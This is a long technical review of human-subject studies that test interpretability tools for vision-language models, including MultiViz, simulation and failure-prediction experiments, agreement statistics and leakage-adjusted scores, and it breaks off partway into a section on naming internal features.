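# User studies of interpretability tools for multimodal models: what they measure and how they are designed

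## What do these tools show, and how are they tested on people?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes two or more kinds of input, such as an image and a sentence, or the picture, sound and transcript of a video. Models that take images and text and produce text or a label are called vision-language models (VLMs). A common test for them is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about an image. In one example from CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered pictures of simple objects with automatically generated questions, the model must give the colour of the object that has the same shape as the large brown matte one. To answer properly, it has to find the brown object, identify its shape, find the other object of that shape and report its colour.

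If the model's answer is wrong, it may have missed an object, matched the words about the brown one to something else in the scene, or identified everything correctly and then named the wrong colour. A right answer is not much more informative, because it could be a lucky guess. Interpretability tools display the words, image regions or internal features that lie behind an answer. Researchers can find out whether such a display helps people only by giving them a task to do with it and measuring how well they do.

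### The four stages of MultiViz

MultiViz is a good main example because it puts several kinds of display on one web page and its developers tested it on people. *MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) divides the interpretation of a multimodal model into four stages and applies the tool to eight models, including LXMERT (2019), which answers questions about photographs, and CLIP (2021), which matches images with captions.

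The first stage measures how important each input is on its own. MultiViz gives every word and image region an attribution, a score for how much that part contributed to the output. One way to get this score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that part changed very slightly. Another is LIME, which the VQA version of the tool uses. LIME alters parts of the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The tool shows the scores as a heatmap over the image and highlighting over the words.

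These scores treat the question and the image separately. In the CLEVR example, they might highlight "brown" in the question and the brown object in the picture, but the user would still not know whether the model had connected the two. The second stage looks for that connection, called a cross-modal interaction. Liang and colleagues take their definition from statistics. They treat the model as a function f(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is part of one input (such as a word) and x₂ is part of the other (such as an image region). The two parts interact unless f(x₁, x₂) can be written as g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), in which case each contributes separately.

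We can turn the definition into a test by taking derivatives. If f = 2x₁ + 3x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2. This does not depend on x₂, so differentiating again with respect to x₂ gives 0. If we add a product term, so that f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂, the first derivative becomes 2 + 4x₂ and the second becomes 4, because the separate contributions drop out and only the interaction is left.

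MultiViz does the same with a neural network. The user picks a word, such as "birds". The software computes the gradient of the output with respect to that word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model), sums the gradient's components, and then computes the gradient of that sum with respect to every pixel or detected object. Large values mark the places whose effect on the output depends on the word. In the published example, the large values fall on the birds in the photograph.

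The definition averages over all possible inputs, but the tool computes the value only for the image and question on the screen, so a blank map does not prove that the model never combines images and questions. The method's main advantage is speed. It needs one run of the model, while DIME, an older technique that separates the interaction from the individual contributions by approximating averages, needs up to 10,000. For VQA, Liang and colleagues nonetheless used DIME as the standard display at this stage, and offered the second-order gradient on request when participants were sorting errors.

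The third stage of MultiViz examines the model's features, the intermediate numbers it computes between the input and the answer. MultiViz uses the features in the layer just before the output. For a given feature, it repeats the first two stages with the feature in place of the answer, so that the user sees which words and regions activate it. It also retrieves the other examples in the dataset that activate the feature most strongly, and the user studies showed three of these. If all three are questions about what a surface is made of, a user may reasonably guess that the feature has to do with materials.

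The last stage connects features to answers. MultiViz fits a linear model that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the features, choosing the weights β so as to minimise

(1/2N) · (sum of squared errors) + λ₁ · Σ|β| + λ₂ · Σβ²

where N is the number of examples. The λ₁ term penalises every weight that differs from zero, and in practice it sets most of them to exactly zero. This is what makes the display readable: the user sees the five features with the largest weights for an answer. Those weights belong to the fitted linear model, however, so this part of the display is only as accurate as the fit.

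This last stage also makes the tool dated, because it suits models that pick an answer from a fixed list, as LXMERT does, while current VLMs mostly write their answers word by word. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks in which a model generates text, such as captioning, would need new stages.

### A faithful display can still be useless

Faithfulness is how accurately a display reflects what the model computed, and researchers can sometimes check it without participants. The CLEVR dataset records where every object is, so Liang and colleagues could take 52 pairs of a question phrase and the object it refers to, and count how often the second-order gradient was strongest on that object. For MDETR, which has 99.5% accuracy on CLEVR, the right object ranked first in 55.8% of cases and in the top two in 80.7%. For an older, simpler model with 68.5% accuracy, the figures were 21.2% and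 32.7%.

They argue that a nearly perfect model must be linking phrases to the right objects, so they treat the MDETR result as evidence of faithfulness. That seems fair for MDETR, but the check is ambiguous for the weaker model, because a heatmap on the wrong object could come from a bad display or from a model that linked the phrase to the wrong object. Results were also much worse on Flickr-30k, a set of captioned photographs, where the method recovered 44% of the objects for ViLT and 35% for CLIP, compared with 34% for random matching. The display can therefore be close to noise for some models even if it is fairly informative about others.

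Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may not help a person guess the model's answer. If the question is how many birds are in the picture and the heatmap correctly covers the birds, the person learns that the model used the birds, which they would have assumed anyway, but not whether it answered three or four. Liang and colleagues also warn that beyond a certain point more information is probably not useful and may overwhelm the user, and that showing every layer would multiply the number of images to look at.

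A display can also look sensible to everybody and still misrepresent the model's computation. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, therefore treats usefulness to people and accuracy about the model as separate requirements, each needing its own kind of evaluation.

### The kinds of evidence

Tool makers offer several kinds of evidence that their displays help, and they vary a lot in strength.

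The weakest kind of test is the case study, in which the makers use the tool themselves and describe what they found. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name for transformers, the type of network behind most recent VLMs. The tool displays attention, the weights that govern how much each word or image patch draws on the others as the network updates its representations. It also plots these representations as points on a plane, layer by layer. To demonstrate the tool, Aflalo and colleagues analysed KD-VLP, a model, on questions about film scenes. In one scene, a little girl runs towards a couple in a garden. The researchers took the set of attention weights that linked image and text most strongly on average and drew it as a heatmap. The heatmap concentrated on the girl for the word that stands for her, and on the plants for the word "plants".

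The demonstration shows that the tool can produce a sensible heatmap. But the people reading the heatmap had built the tool and picked the example, and they already knew the model's answer. They had no task they could get wrong, so the demonstration could not have produced evidence against the tool.

Interviews with outside experts are somewhat better, because outsiders notice confusing labels or missing functions that a tool's makers no longer see. M2Lens, which presents a tool for models that detect sentiment in video, relied on such interviews. But interviews still record opinions, and a person can be sincerely enthusiastic about a tool that makes no difference to their work.

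Ratings express opinions as numbers, which allows comparison. For example, *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) describes a method that explains an image classifier's decision with a few phrases, such as "yellow beak with colored tip". In its user study, 39 volunteers looked at images, predictions and explanations and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the explanation named visible features, described the image faithfully, and had a causal relationship to the prediction. The full method scored higher than two alternatives, one of which took its phrases from a language model that had not seen the training images.

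This is stronger evidence than a case study offers, because the ratings could have favoured the alternatives. But the word "faithfully" could mislead, because the volunteers could judge only whether the phrases were true of the picture. Elsewhere in this field, faithfulness means that an explanation is true of the model's computation, which the volunteers had no way to check. If a classifier recognised puffins mainly by the sea behind them, its explanation could still mention beaks, and a volunteer looking at a puffin would have good reason to rate that explanation 5.

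A controlled task gives the most direct evidence of whether a tool helps people. Participants do a task with a measurable outcome, and the researchers vary what they see. Each version of the experiment is a condition, and each test case, such as one image with its question, is an item. The most informative condition is often the no-visualisation baseline, in which people do the same task without the tool's displays. Suppose participants with a heatmap correctly predict a VQA model's answer 80% of the time. If participants without the heatmap also reach 80%, the heatmap has not improved their predictions. This can happen because VQA models are often right, so people who simply answer the question themselves will often give the same answer as the model.

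### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

A second way to sort evaluations is by how closely they resemble the tool's eventual use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three categories for this, which much of the field has since adopted.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool with real users doing the real task. If a tool is meant to help doctors make diagnoses, researchers have doctors use it to make diagnoses and measure whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. A tool may help more than no explanation but much less than a note from a colleague.

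In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Laypeople can take part, which makes the study larger and cheaper. One such task is forward simulation (called model simulation in this report), where participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would change the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a forced choice, where people pick the better of two explanations in their view. The category thus includes measures of both opinion and performance, and readers can't tell from the label "human-grounded" alone which kind a study used.

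Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of human participants, as in the CLEVR check of MultiViz. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it appropriate when human experiments have already validated the type of explanation, when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical.

MultiViz has all three kinds of evidence, but in very unequal amounts. Besides the faithfulness checks, it reports human-grounded experiments in which participants predicted answers, named features and sorted errors. The nearest thing to an application was a debugging exercise with three participants. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes application-grounded evaluation as rare in language research too, because each evaluation is specific to its application and takes a long time. Simplified tasks are easier to run, but relying on them means assuming that success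 carries over to the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed that link among the field's open problems. They suggested recording how well many methods perform on many real tasks and looking for the factors that explain the results, which they expected to be expensive.

### How often researchers test people

Most papers on explanation methods appear to involve no participants, although the share depends heavily on how one counts. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the full collection, included some form of human study.

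The figure is very likely too low. The search required a word like "human" or "user" shortly before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", and the word "study" was not on the list. It would have missed an abstract that mentions only a "user study". It would also have missed the abstract of MultiViz, which reports what users managed to do with the tool but contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five evaluated its method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. The two surveys cover different sets of papers, so their numbers do not contradict each other. A reasonable estimate is between a few per cent and a fifth, which means that most papers do not test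 their methods on people.

The 128 studies also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with a plainly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) covers peer-reviewed work from January 2020 to January 2024 on multimodal models that use attention, including some language-only models with several input streams. It sorts the papers by how each evaluated its explanations. Eighteen measured faithfulness in some way. Under human-centred evaluation, it lists 47 qualitative entries (some papers appear more than once) and three papers with quantitative measures.

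The newer toolkits have different aims, and at least one of them has no user study. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, present VLM-Lens, software that extracts the internal outputs of 16 VLMs and more than 30 variants, including Qwen2-VL and LLaVA. They evaluate it with two demonstrations and measurements of running time and memory. In one demonstration, they trained small classifiers on the extracted outputs to test whether these carried information about colour, shape or material. In the other, they looked at how LLaVA represents a colour word printed in a different colour. This is a reasonable way to check that the software works. VLM-Lens is for researchers who write their own analyses, so a user study would have to test something like whether they find faults faster with it than without. The toolkit does not yet support gradient-based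 heatmaps, so anyone repeating the MultiViz experiments on these models would have to write that part themselves.

### Who sees what: two experimental designs

Studies that compare conditions can use a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one condition. Liang and colleagues did this when they split 15 people into five groups of three and showed each group a different selection of the MultiViz stages. With this design, a participant's experience with one condition can't affect their results in another. But the groups also differ in their members, and in a small group one unusually careful person can noticeably shift the average.

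In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through every condition, so each person serves as their own comparison. This removes differences in ability, but memory and practice can affect the results. A participant who has seen a photograph with its heatmap cannot then see the same photograph without it as if for the first time. Researchers usually address this by rotating the conditions, so that half the participants get items 1 to 10 with the display and items 11 to 20 without, and the other half get the reverse. Even then, someone who has seen ten heatmaps may have learned how the model tends to behave and will use that knowledge in the round without heatmaps too, which makes the display look less helpful than it was.

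### Measuring agreement when nobody knows the right answer

Some tasks have a ground truth, an independently known correct answer against which researchers can score the participants. Others do not. Nobody has a list of what LXMERT's features really mean. Researchers then often fall back on inter-rater agreement, the extent to which participants give the same labels. Raw agreement is misleading, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

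alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Negative values mean less than chance.

Imagine three raters who label four features as having to do with either colour or material.

| Feature | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pairs of raters who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | colour | colour | colour | 0 of 3 |
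| B | material | material | material | 0 of 3 |
| C | colour | colour | material | 2 of 3 |
| D | colour | material | material | 2 of 3 |

Four of the 12 pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement is 4/12, or 0.333. For the expected disagreement, put all 12 labels in a hat. Six are "colour" and six are "material". Draw one label, then another without putting the first back: of the 11 that remain, six differ from the one already drawn, so the chance of a mismatch is 6/11, or 0.545. Alpha is then 1 − 0.333/0.545, which is 0.39. The raters agreed in two thirds of the pairs, yet more than half of that agreement is what chance alone would give. (This short calculation works when every rater labels every item and the labels have no natural order.)

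Lopsided labels change the result even more. Suppose all three raters say "colour" for A, B and C, and for D two say "colour" and one says "material". Ten of the 12 pairs agree, so the observed disagreement is 2/12. But 11 of the 12 labels are "colour", so the disagreement expected from drawing two labels at random is also 2/12, and alpha is 0. Because almost every label is the same, the ratings give no evidence that the raters can tell the two kinds of feature apart.

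Alpha measures only whether people agree, so it can be high even when the same heatmap has misled all of them. Studies have to rely on alpha more for some of the main tasks in this literature than for others.

| Task | What it measures | Is there a ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's answers or failures | Whether people can anticipate what the model will do | Yes: the model's actual output, or whether that output was correct |
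| Naming internal features | Whether people describe a feature in the same way, and how confident they are | No |
| Sorting errors by cause | Whether people assign an error to the same stage of processing | Usually not: the true cause of a naturally occurring error is rarely known |
| Judging the model's answers | Whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones | Yes: the correct answer to the question |

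## Do the tools help people predict a model's answers and failures?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) bases its whole evaluation on the idea that people understand a model's rules if they can apply them to predict its output correctly on new inputs.

Researchers also use failure prediction, an easier version of model simulation in which participants predict only whether the model's answer will be correct. For example, if the model is asked "How many people are there?" about a photograph of a crowded beach, someone who knows that it counts badly can predict a failure without knowing whether it will answer 4 or 10. Failure prediction therefore requires less knowledge of the model, and participants who guess at random will be right about half the time. But it is closer to what many users need, which is knowing when not to rely on the model. Chandrasekaran,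 Yadav and colleagues (2017) used both tasks in *It Takes Two to Tango*. They hid the model's answer during failure prediction because participants could otherwise have checked it against the picture.

### Participants who simply answer the question

People can often match a model's answer just by answering the question themselves. The VQA model that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used answered 62.2% of test questions correctly, and people answered 83.3% correctly. If people and the model made their mistakes independently, both would be right on about 52% of questions (0.622 × 0.833). If the questions were multiple choice with one correct option, a person who ignored the display and just answered them would match the model on all of that 52%.

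In a hypothetical 20-question test, the model got 14 questions right and 6 wrong. Ana ignores the heatmaps and answers every question correctly herself. Ben studies the heatmaps and tries to work out where the model went wrong.

| | Matches when the model was right (14 items) | Matches when the model was wrong (6 items) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 0 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Ben | 11 | 3 | 14 of 20 (70%) |

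Ana and Ben have the same total, but only Ben predicted any of the model's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report the two columns separately, or choose the items so that the model is wrong on half of them, in which case Ana's strategy would score only 50%.

Failure prediction has a similar shortcut, which is to always predict success. A participant who does this is right exactly as often as the model, so a score of 70% is unimpressive if the model's accuracy is also 70%.

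### Feedback helped, but explanations did not

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested both tasks on 280 crowd workers, who do short paid jobs online. The model was a VQA system from 2016 that picks its answer from a list of 1,000. Each worker got one of seven questions, such as "What room is this?" or "What color is the umbrella?", and saw 100 images with that question. The first 50 images were for training and the other 50 for testing. Nobody could take part twice, because what they had learned about the model in one condition would have affected the next.

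The researchers varied two things. Some workers received feedback during training: after each prediction, they saw whether the model had answered correctly (in failure prediction) or what it had answered (in model simulation), along with a running score. Some also saw one of three kinds of explanation before they made their prediction:

- a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves;
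- attention maps over the image and the words of the question;
- a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that marks the image regions behind the model's top answer.

In failure prediction, feedback raised workers' average score by 13.09 points, from 62.66% to about 76%. A worker who always predicted success would have scored 58.29%. In model simulation, feedback raised the average from 21.27% to 51.11%.

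The low starting score in model simulation is partly due to the choice of images. The researchers paired each question with random photographs, many of them unrelated to it. The model answers anyway, so a worker may have to guess which colour it will give for an umbrella that isn't there. This makes the test harder, but it also limits how well workers can do with Ana's strategy.

The model often answers "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture. A worker who discovered the model's most common answer to their question and gave it every time would have scored 31.43%, about 10 points above the workers without feedback, so up to a third of the gain could come from this strategy. The other 20 points require some knowledge of how the answer changes with the image. For example, workers noticed that the model's counts of people depended on the general look of a scene, because it was bad at detailed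 counting. Since each worker saw only one question, however, the experiment doesn't show whether this knowledge would carry over to other questions.

None of the explanations produced a statistically significant gain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried them in three ways: together with feedback throughout, during the test for workers who had received no feedback, and during training only. When the researchers piloted the tasks on themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

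The explanations may still have been useful. With 280 workers and more than ten conditions, the average condition had fewer than 28 people, so the study could have missed a benefit of a few points. The heatmaps also contained some information about failures. A small neural network trained on the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap predicted the model's failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for a network trained on the question and ordinary image features. But the networks learned from two thirds of a large dataset, while the workers had 50 images.

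### More stages, higher scores: the MultiViz experiment

Liang and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with MultiViz. They tested model simulation on three models: LXMERT, which answers questions about images (VQA 2.0); LRTF, which predicts a film's genre from its poster and plot summary (MM-IMDb); and MulT, which classifies the sentiment of a speaker in a video as positive or negative (CMU-MOSEI).

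For each dataset, 15 people took part, in five groups of three. All had or were studying for a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and knew at least the basics of machine learning. An instructor explained the displays and, for LXMERT and LRTF, worked through one or two examples with them. Each participant then predicted the model's answer on 20 items. The table gives each group's average score, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

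| What participants saw | VQA 2.0 | MM-IMDb | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each input | 55.0% (0.39) | 50.0% (0.34) | 71.7% (0.39) |
| + cross-modal interactions | 65.0% (0.50) | 53.7% (0.51) | 76.7% (0.45) |
| + what activates the top features in this item | 61.7% (0.57) | 56.7% (0.59) | 78.3% (0.42) |
| + similar examples from the dataset | 71.7% (0.61) | 61.7% (0.43) | 100% (1.00) |
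| + weights of the features (full MultiViz) | 81.7% (0.86) | 65.0% (0.60) | 100% (1.00) |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because each score comes from only 60 predictions (three people predicting 20 items each). The rise from 55.0% to 81.7% on VQA 2.0 means 49 correct predictions instead of 33. The 53.7% must be an error, since 60 predictions can give 53.3% or 55.0% but nothing in between. Individual scores could also differ a lot. On MM-IMDb, the group that saw only input importance had a standard deviation of 13.2 points, almost as large as the 15-point gain from adding all the other stages.

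Liang and colleagues tested two more combinations on VQA 2.0. A group that saw the weights and what activates the top features in the current item scored 51.7%, while a group that saw the weights and similar examples scored 71.7%. The paper lists 21 users in the text but 15 in the table, probably because there were seven groups of three and the table leaves out these two.

The gain may come largely from the retrieved similar examples and much less from the heatmaps. On VQA 2.0, the four groups without similar examples scored between 51.7% and 65.0%, and the three groups with them scored between 71.7% and 81.7%. On CMU-MOSEI, the score rose from 78.3% to 100% at the stage that added similar examples. However, each condition had only three people, which is too few to be confident about any single step.

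Liang and colleagues repeated the VQA test of the full tool with 100 items instead of 20 and obtained 80%, close to the original 81.7%. This makes it less likely that the original items were unusually easy. But they did not repeat the weaker conditions on the larger set, so the result does not confirm the difference between conditions.

The most important gap is that no group predicted the models' answers from the image and question alone. Every group saw at least one kind of display, so we can't tell how the 55.0% for input importance compares with what people manage without the tool. Random guessing would give about 27% on the VQA sheet, where most items had four options and a couple had two, but a person who can see the picture will do much better than that by answering the question themselves.

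Liang and colleagues say that participants could simulate the model whether or not its answer was correct, but they report only an overall score for each condition, without separate scores for the model's right and wrong answers. The participants who scored 81.7% may have been very good at anticipating LXMERT's mistakes, or they may have resembled Ana, who would also have scored well if LXMERT answered most of the 20 questions correctly.

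### Explanations that helped when the model was wrong

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, did split their results in this way. They studied failure prediction with a VQA model based on a 2017 design, and they had a control group that never saw an explanation. The other five groups saw the following:

- a heatmap of the model's attention;
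- the same heatmap, which participants could then redraw to see whether the model's answer changed;
- a version of the heatmap that highlights whole objects;
- boxes around the five most attended objects, a diagram of how objects in the scene relate to one another, and a written explanation;
- all of these displays together.

Each group had 15 people. Participants worked for up to an hour and completed 10,513 trials in total, drawn from a pool of 3,969 image-question pairs that excluded yes/no and counting questions. In the explanation groups, blocks of five trials with explanations alternated with blocks of five without. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers with their probabilities. Because the control group also received this feedback, it is a fairly demanding comparison.

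People who saw explanations predicted whether the model would succeed or fail more accurately than the control group, and the improvement came mainly from trials where the model was wrong. The difference was statistically significant on those trials (p < 0.0001) but not on trials where the model was right (p = 0.061). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. Both p-values are probably too low, because the test appears to treat all the trials as independent, although they came from only 90 people.

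An explanation could improve predictions of failure just by making people more suspicious. Someone who predicts failure more often will catch more of the model's mistakes but also reject more of its correct answers. Predictions did not change significantly when the model was right, which is some evidence against this interpretation.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them. Before each prediction in the explanation blocks, they rated how helpful the explanation was. High ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong. This would happen if people rate an explanation as helpful when it looks reasonable. A heatmap centred on the object in the question suggests that the model will answer correctly, so it misleads people who trust it when the model attends to the right object but still gets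 the answer wrong.

The group that saw all the explanations did no better than the others. Interviews afterwards suggested this was because there was too much information and the displays sometimes contradicted each other. This group was also much slower, completing an average of 56 trials each, compared with 275 in the control group. The people who could redraw the attention map were more confident in their predictions than the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average.

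The boxes, the diagram and the written explanation relied on people's descriptions of the photographs, from a dataset called Visual Genome. The model's attention only determined which descriptions to show. If these displays improved predictions, it may be partly because they pointed out something in the picture that the participant had missed.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The number of possible answers may explain the difference between MultiViz and the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. One item on the MultiViz answer sheet offered "skis", "snow", "shoes" and "ground". If the heatmap covers the snow, a participant can pick "snow" with some confidence. With 1,000 possible answers, the same heatmap could fit "snow", "skiing", "winter" and many others. A short list makes guessing easier for everybody, but it can also make a vague hint usable, which would make a display look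 more helpful.

This can't be the whole explanation. Of the 22 items on the sheet, including two practice items, nine had numbers as options, and a heatmap that covers the right objects doesn't show which number the model will give. Also, failure prediction has only two possible answers, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no significant benefit there either.

Training might matter too. The MultiViz participants knew some machine learning and had an instructor, while the crowd workers interpreted attention maps on their own. But expertise alone is probably not enough, since even the researchers who ran the 2018 experiment saw patterns that weren't there. Nobody has given the same items to both kinds of participant, so the size of training's effect is unknown.

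The different baselines seem more important. In the 2018 experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared attention maps and heatmaps with no explanation, and did not test similar examples. In the MultiViz experiment, Liang and colleagues compared heatmaps plus further displays with heatmaps alone, and had no group without explanations. Both results can be right, because heatmaps may add little to what people can work out for themselves, while similar examples may add something that heatmaps lack.

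The disagreement between Chandrasekaran et al. and Alipour et al. is harder to resolve, because both tested failure prediction, showed attention maps and had a group without explanations. The studies differ in the variety of their questions. A worker who sees "Is it raining?" 100 times can learn from feedback how the model tends to answer, so an explanation adds little. With thousands of different questions, these tendencies are harder to spot, and an explanation of the current case may help more. The analyses also differ. Chandrasekaran et al. reported average accuracy over all items, which could have hidden a benefit on the model's wrong answers, especially if the explanations slightly reduced accuracy on the right ones.

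### When the display gives away the answer

An explanation can give away the model's answer, which researchers call leakage. If a heatmap were red whenever the model answered "yes" and blue whenever it answered "no", participants would soon predict every answer without knowing how the model arrived at it. Their prediction scores would then not measure understanding. Leakage isn't necessarily a defect in the explanation, since a user who wants to know why the model said "yes" already knows its answer.

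MultiViz may have this problem, because it selects the features with the largest weights for the model's answer and then retrieves the examples that activate those features most. If LXMERT answered "horse", the retrieved pictures may well contain horses, and a participant who has to choose between "cat", "dog", "horse" and "cow" can infer the answer from them. This could also explain the perfect scores on CMU-MOSEI, where there are only two possible answers and a participant just needs to notice whether the retrieved videos are cheerful or gloomy. Researchers could test this conjecture by showing people the retrieved examples without the original item and measuring how often they name the model's answer.

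Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, turned this kind of test into a formula for explanations written in ordinary language. An observer predicts each of the model's answers three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the observer succeeds from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. For every item, the gain from the explanation is

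gain = (1 if correct with input and explanation, else 0) − (1 if correct with input only, else 0)

so it can be −1, 0 or 1. The input-only prediction deals with Ana's strategy, because an item that the observer can predict without the explanation earns no credit. The final score averages the gain within the leaking items and within the non-leaking items, and then takes the mean of the two:

LAS = ½ (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

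Suppose 80 of 100 items leak. The explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 100% on these items and lowers it from 65% to 60% on the other 20. Overall accuracy rises from 69% to 92%, a gain of 23 points. The adjusted score is only (30 − 5)/2, or 12.5 points, because it gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes.

The adjustment can reverse which explanations score higher. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one of the models Hase and colleagues tested chose an answer and wrote a justification for it. An observer with these justifications predicted 92.31% of the model's answers, slightly more than the 90.11% for explanations written by people. But the adjusted score was −1.31 points for the model's justifications and 14.73 for the human explanations, which means the model's justifications mostly restated the answer.

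The correction is only partial, since a leaking item can still earn a full point. The observer was also a language model, T5. As a check, three of the researchers played the observer on 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations leaked the answer correlated moderately with T5's (0.53), but their gains on individual items correlated only weakly with T5's (0.29). The research team also collected ratings from crowd workers and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Ratings therefore don't correct for leakage, and may even favour explanations that leak.

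*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) includes a counterfactual simulation test, in which participants see an input, the model's answer and an explanation, and then predict what the model will do with an altered version of the input. This reduces leakage because an explanation that restates the original answer doesn't reveal the answer to the altered input. For VQA, one could explain the model's answer to "What colour is the cup?" and then ask what it would say if the cup were behind the kettle. However, participants made predictions on the same items first without explanations and then with them, and Colin and colleagues object that people may improve in the second round just from practice.

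Their solution is to remove the explanations before the test. Participants study some images with the model's answers and explanations, then predict its answers on new images without explanations. The explanations therefore can't give away the answers during the test, and participants must rely on what they learned about the model. Colin and colleagues assigned each of 1,150 crowd workers to a single condition. Workers completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. One group saw no explanations, and another saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, in case seeing any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

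The models were image classifiers, so the results do not transfer directly to multimodal models. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by looking at the background instead of the animal. It had misclassified half of the images the workers saw, so that being able to tell huskies from wolves would not help them predict its answers. By the last round, workers who had seen no explanations correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, and those who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1%. Explanations also helped workers predict the answers of a classifier that distinguished two families of leaves.

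Colin and colleagues tried six kinds of heatmap on a classifier that often confused kit foxes and red foxes, and none helped people predict its answers. They suspect that the heatmaps showed which regions of the image influenced the model but not which features of those regions it used. A heatmap that highlights the ear, for example, doesn't show whether the model responds to the ear's length, width or colour. With huskies and wolves, people only had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the snow. The same distinction would explain why a VQA heatmap can be useful for "What is on the ground?" but useless for "How many?"

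Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already used a similar design for VQA. In one condition, workers saw explanations only during training, and the study found no significant benefit, so showing explanations during the test doesn't fully account for their null result. With the explanations removed, though, the experiment tests whether people have learned something general about the model, whereas a developer looking into one strange answer will have the explanation on screen the whole time.

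### Current models

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with human participants on current VLMs. Recent simulation tests of models that process images often replace the human participants with another model. For example, *WeNLEX* (2026) presents a method that explains a chest X-ray classifier in words. In its evaluation, a medical VLM tries to work out the classifier's decision from the explanation alone, the image alone, and both together, which is close to the comparison that Hase and colleagues proposed. Some researchers still test people on explanations of text models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models predict a language model's behaviour before and after seeing that model's own explanations.

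Leakage is probably worse for current VLMs because they can explain their answers in full sentences, and those sentences tend to contain the answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tries to limit this by masking every mention of the predicted answer in a VLM's explanation before another model judges whether the explanation supports the answer. This removes direct restatements but not paraphrases, so if "horse" is masked, a reader can still easily guess it from "it has a mane and a saddle".

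If a VLM answers 95% of the questions in a test correctly, a participant who gives only correct answers will match it 95% of the time, and a random sample of 20 questions will contain about one mistake by the model. Researchers would have to deliberately include questions the model got wrong, as Colin and colleagues did. Most VLMs also answer in free text, so researchers would need either a list of options, which makes the task easier, or a rule for deciding when a participant's wording matches the model's.

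Asking people to predict failures avoids the problem of wording, and there is some evidence that current VLMs fail regularly enough for people to learn the patterns. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when two leading VLMs both get a question wrong, they fail for the same reason in 71–76% of cases, according to labels assigned by GPT-5. A smaller VLM could learn to predict these types of failure from the image and question alone. The crowd workers in the 2018 study needed 50 examples with feedback to learn the quirks of a much weaker model. The same experiment would be fairly cheap to run today.

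## Can people tell what a model's internal feature represents?

Some studies ask participants about a model's internal features instead of its answers. Participants see inputs that strongly activate one feature and say what they think the feature responds to. If the inputs are photographs of a zebra, a barcode and a striped shirt, a participant could reasonably guess "stripes".

There is no established correct answer for what a feature represents, and it may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Studies therefore measure how much participants agree with one another, how confident they are, or how well they predict the feature's response to a new image. Only the predictions can be checked against a correct answer, because software can compute how strongly any image activates the feature.

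### Naming the features of LXMERT

Liang and colleagues tested MultiViz by measuring how much people agreed on what a feature represents and how confident they were in their answers. They split 15 people into three groups of five and showed everyone the same features of LXMERT. After working through one feature with an instructor, each participant wrote down a concept for 12 other features and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The agreement values in the table are Krippendorff's alpha.

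| What participants saw | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
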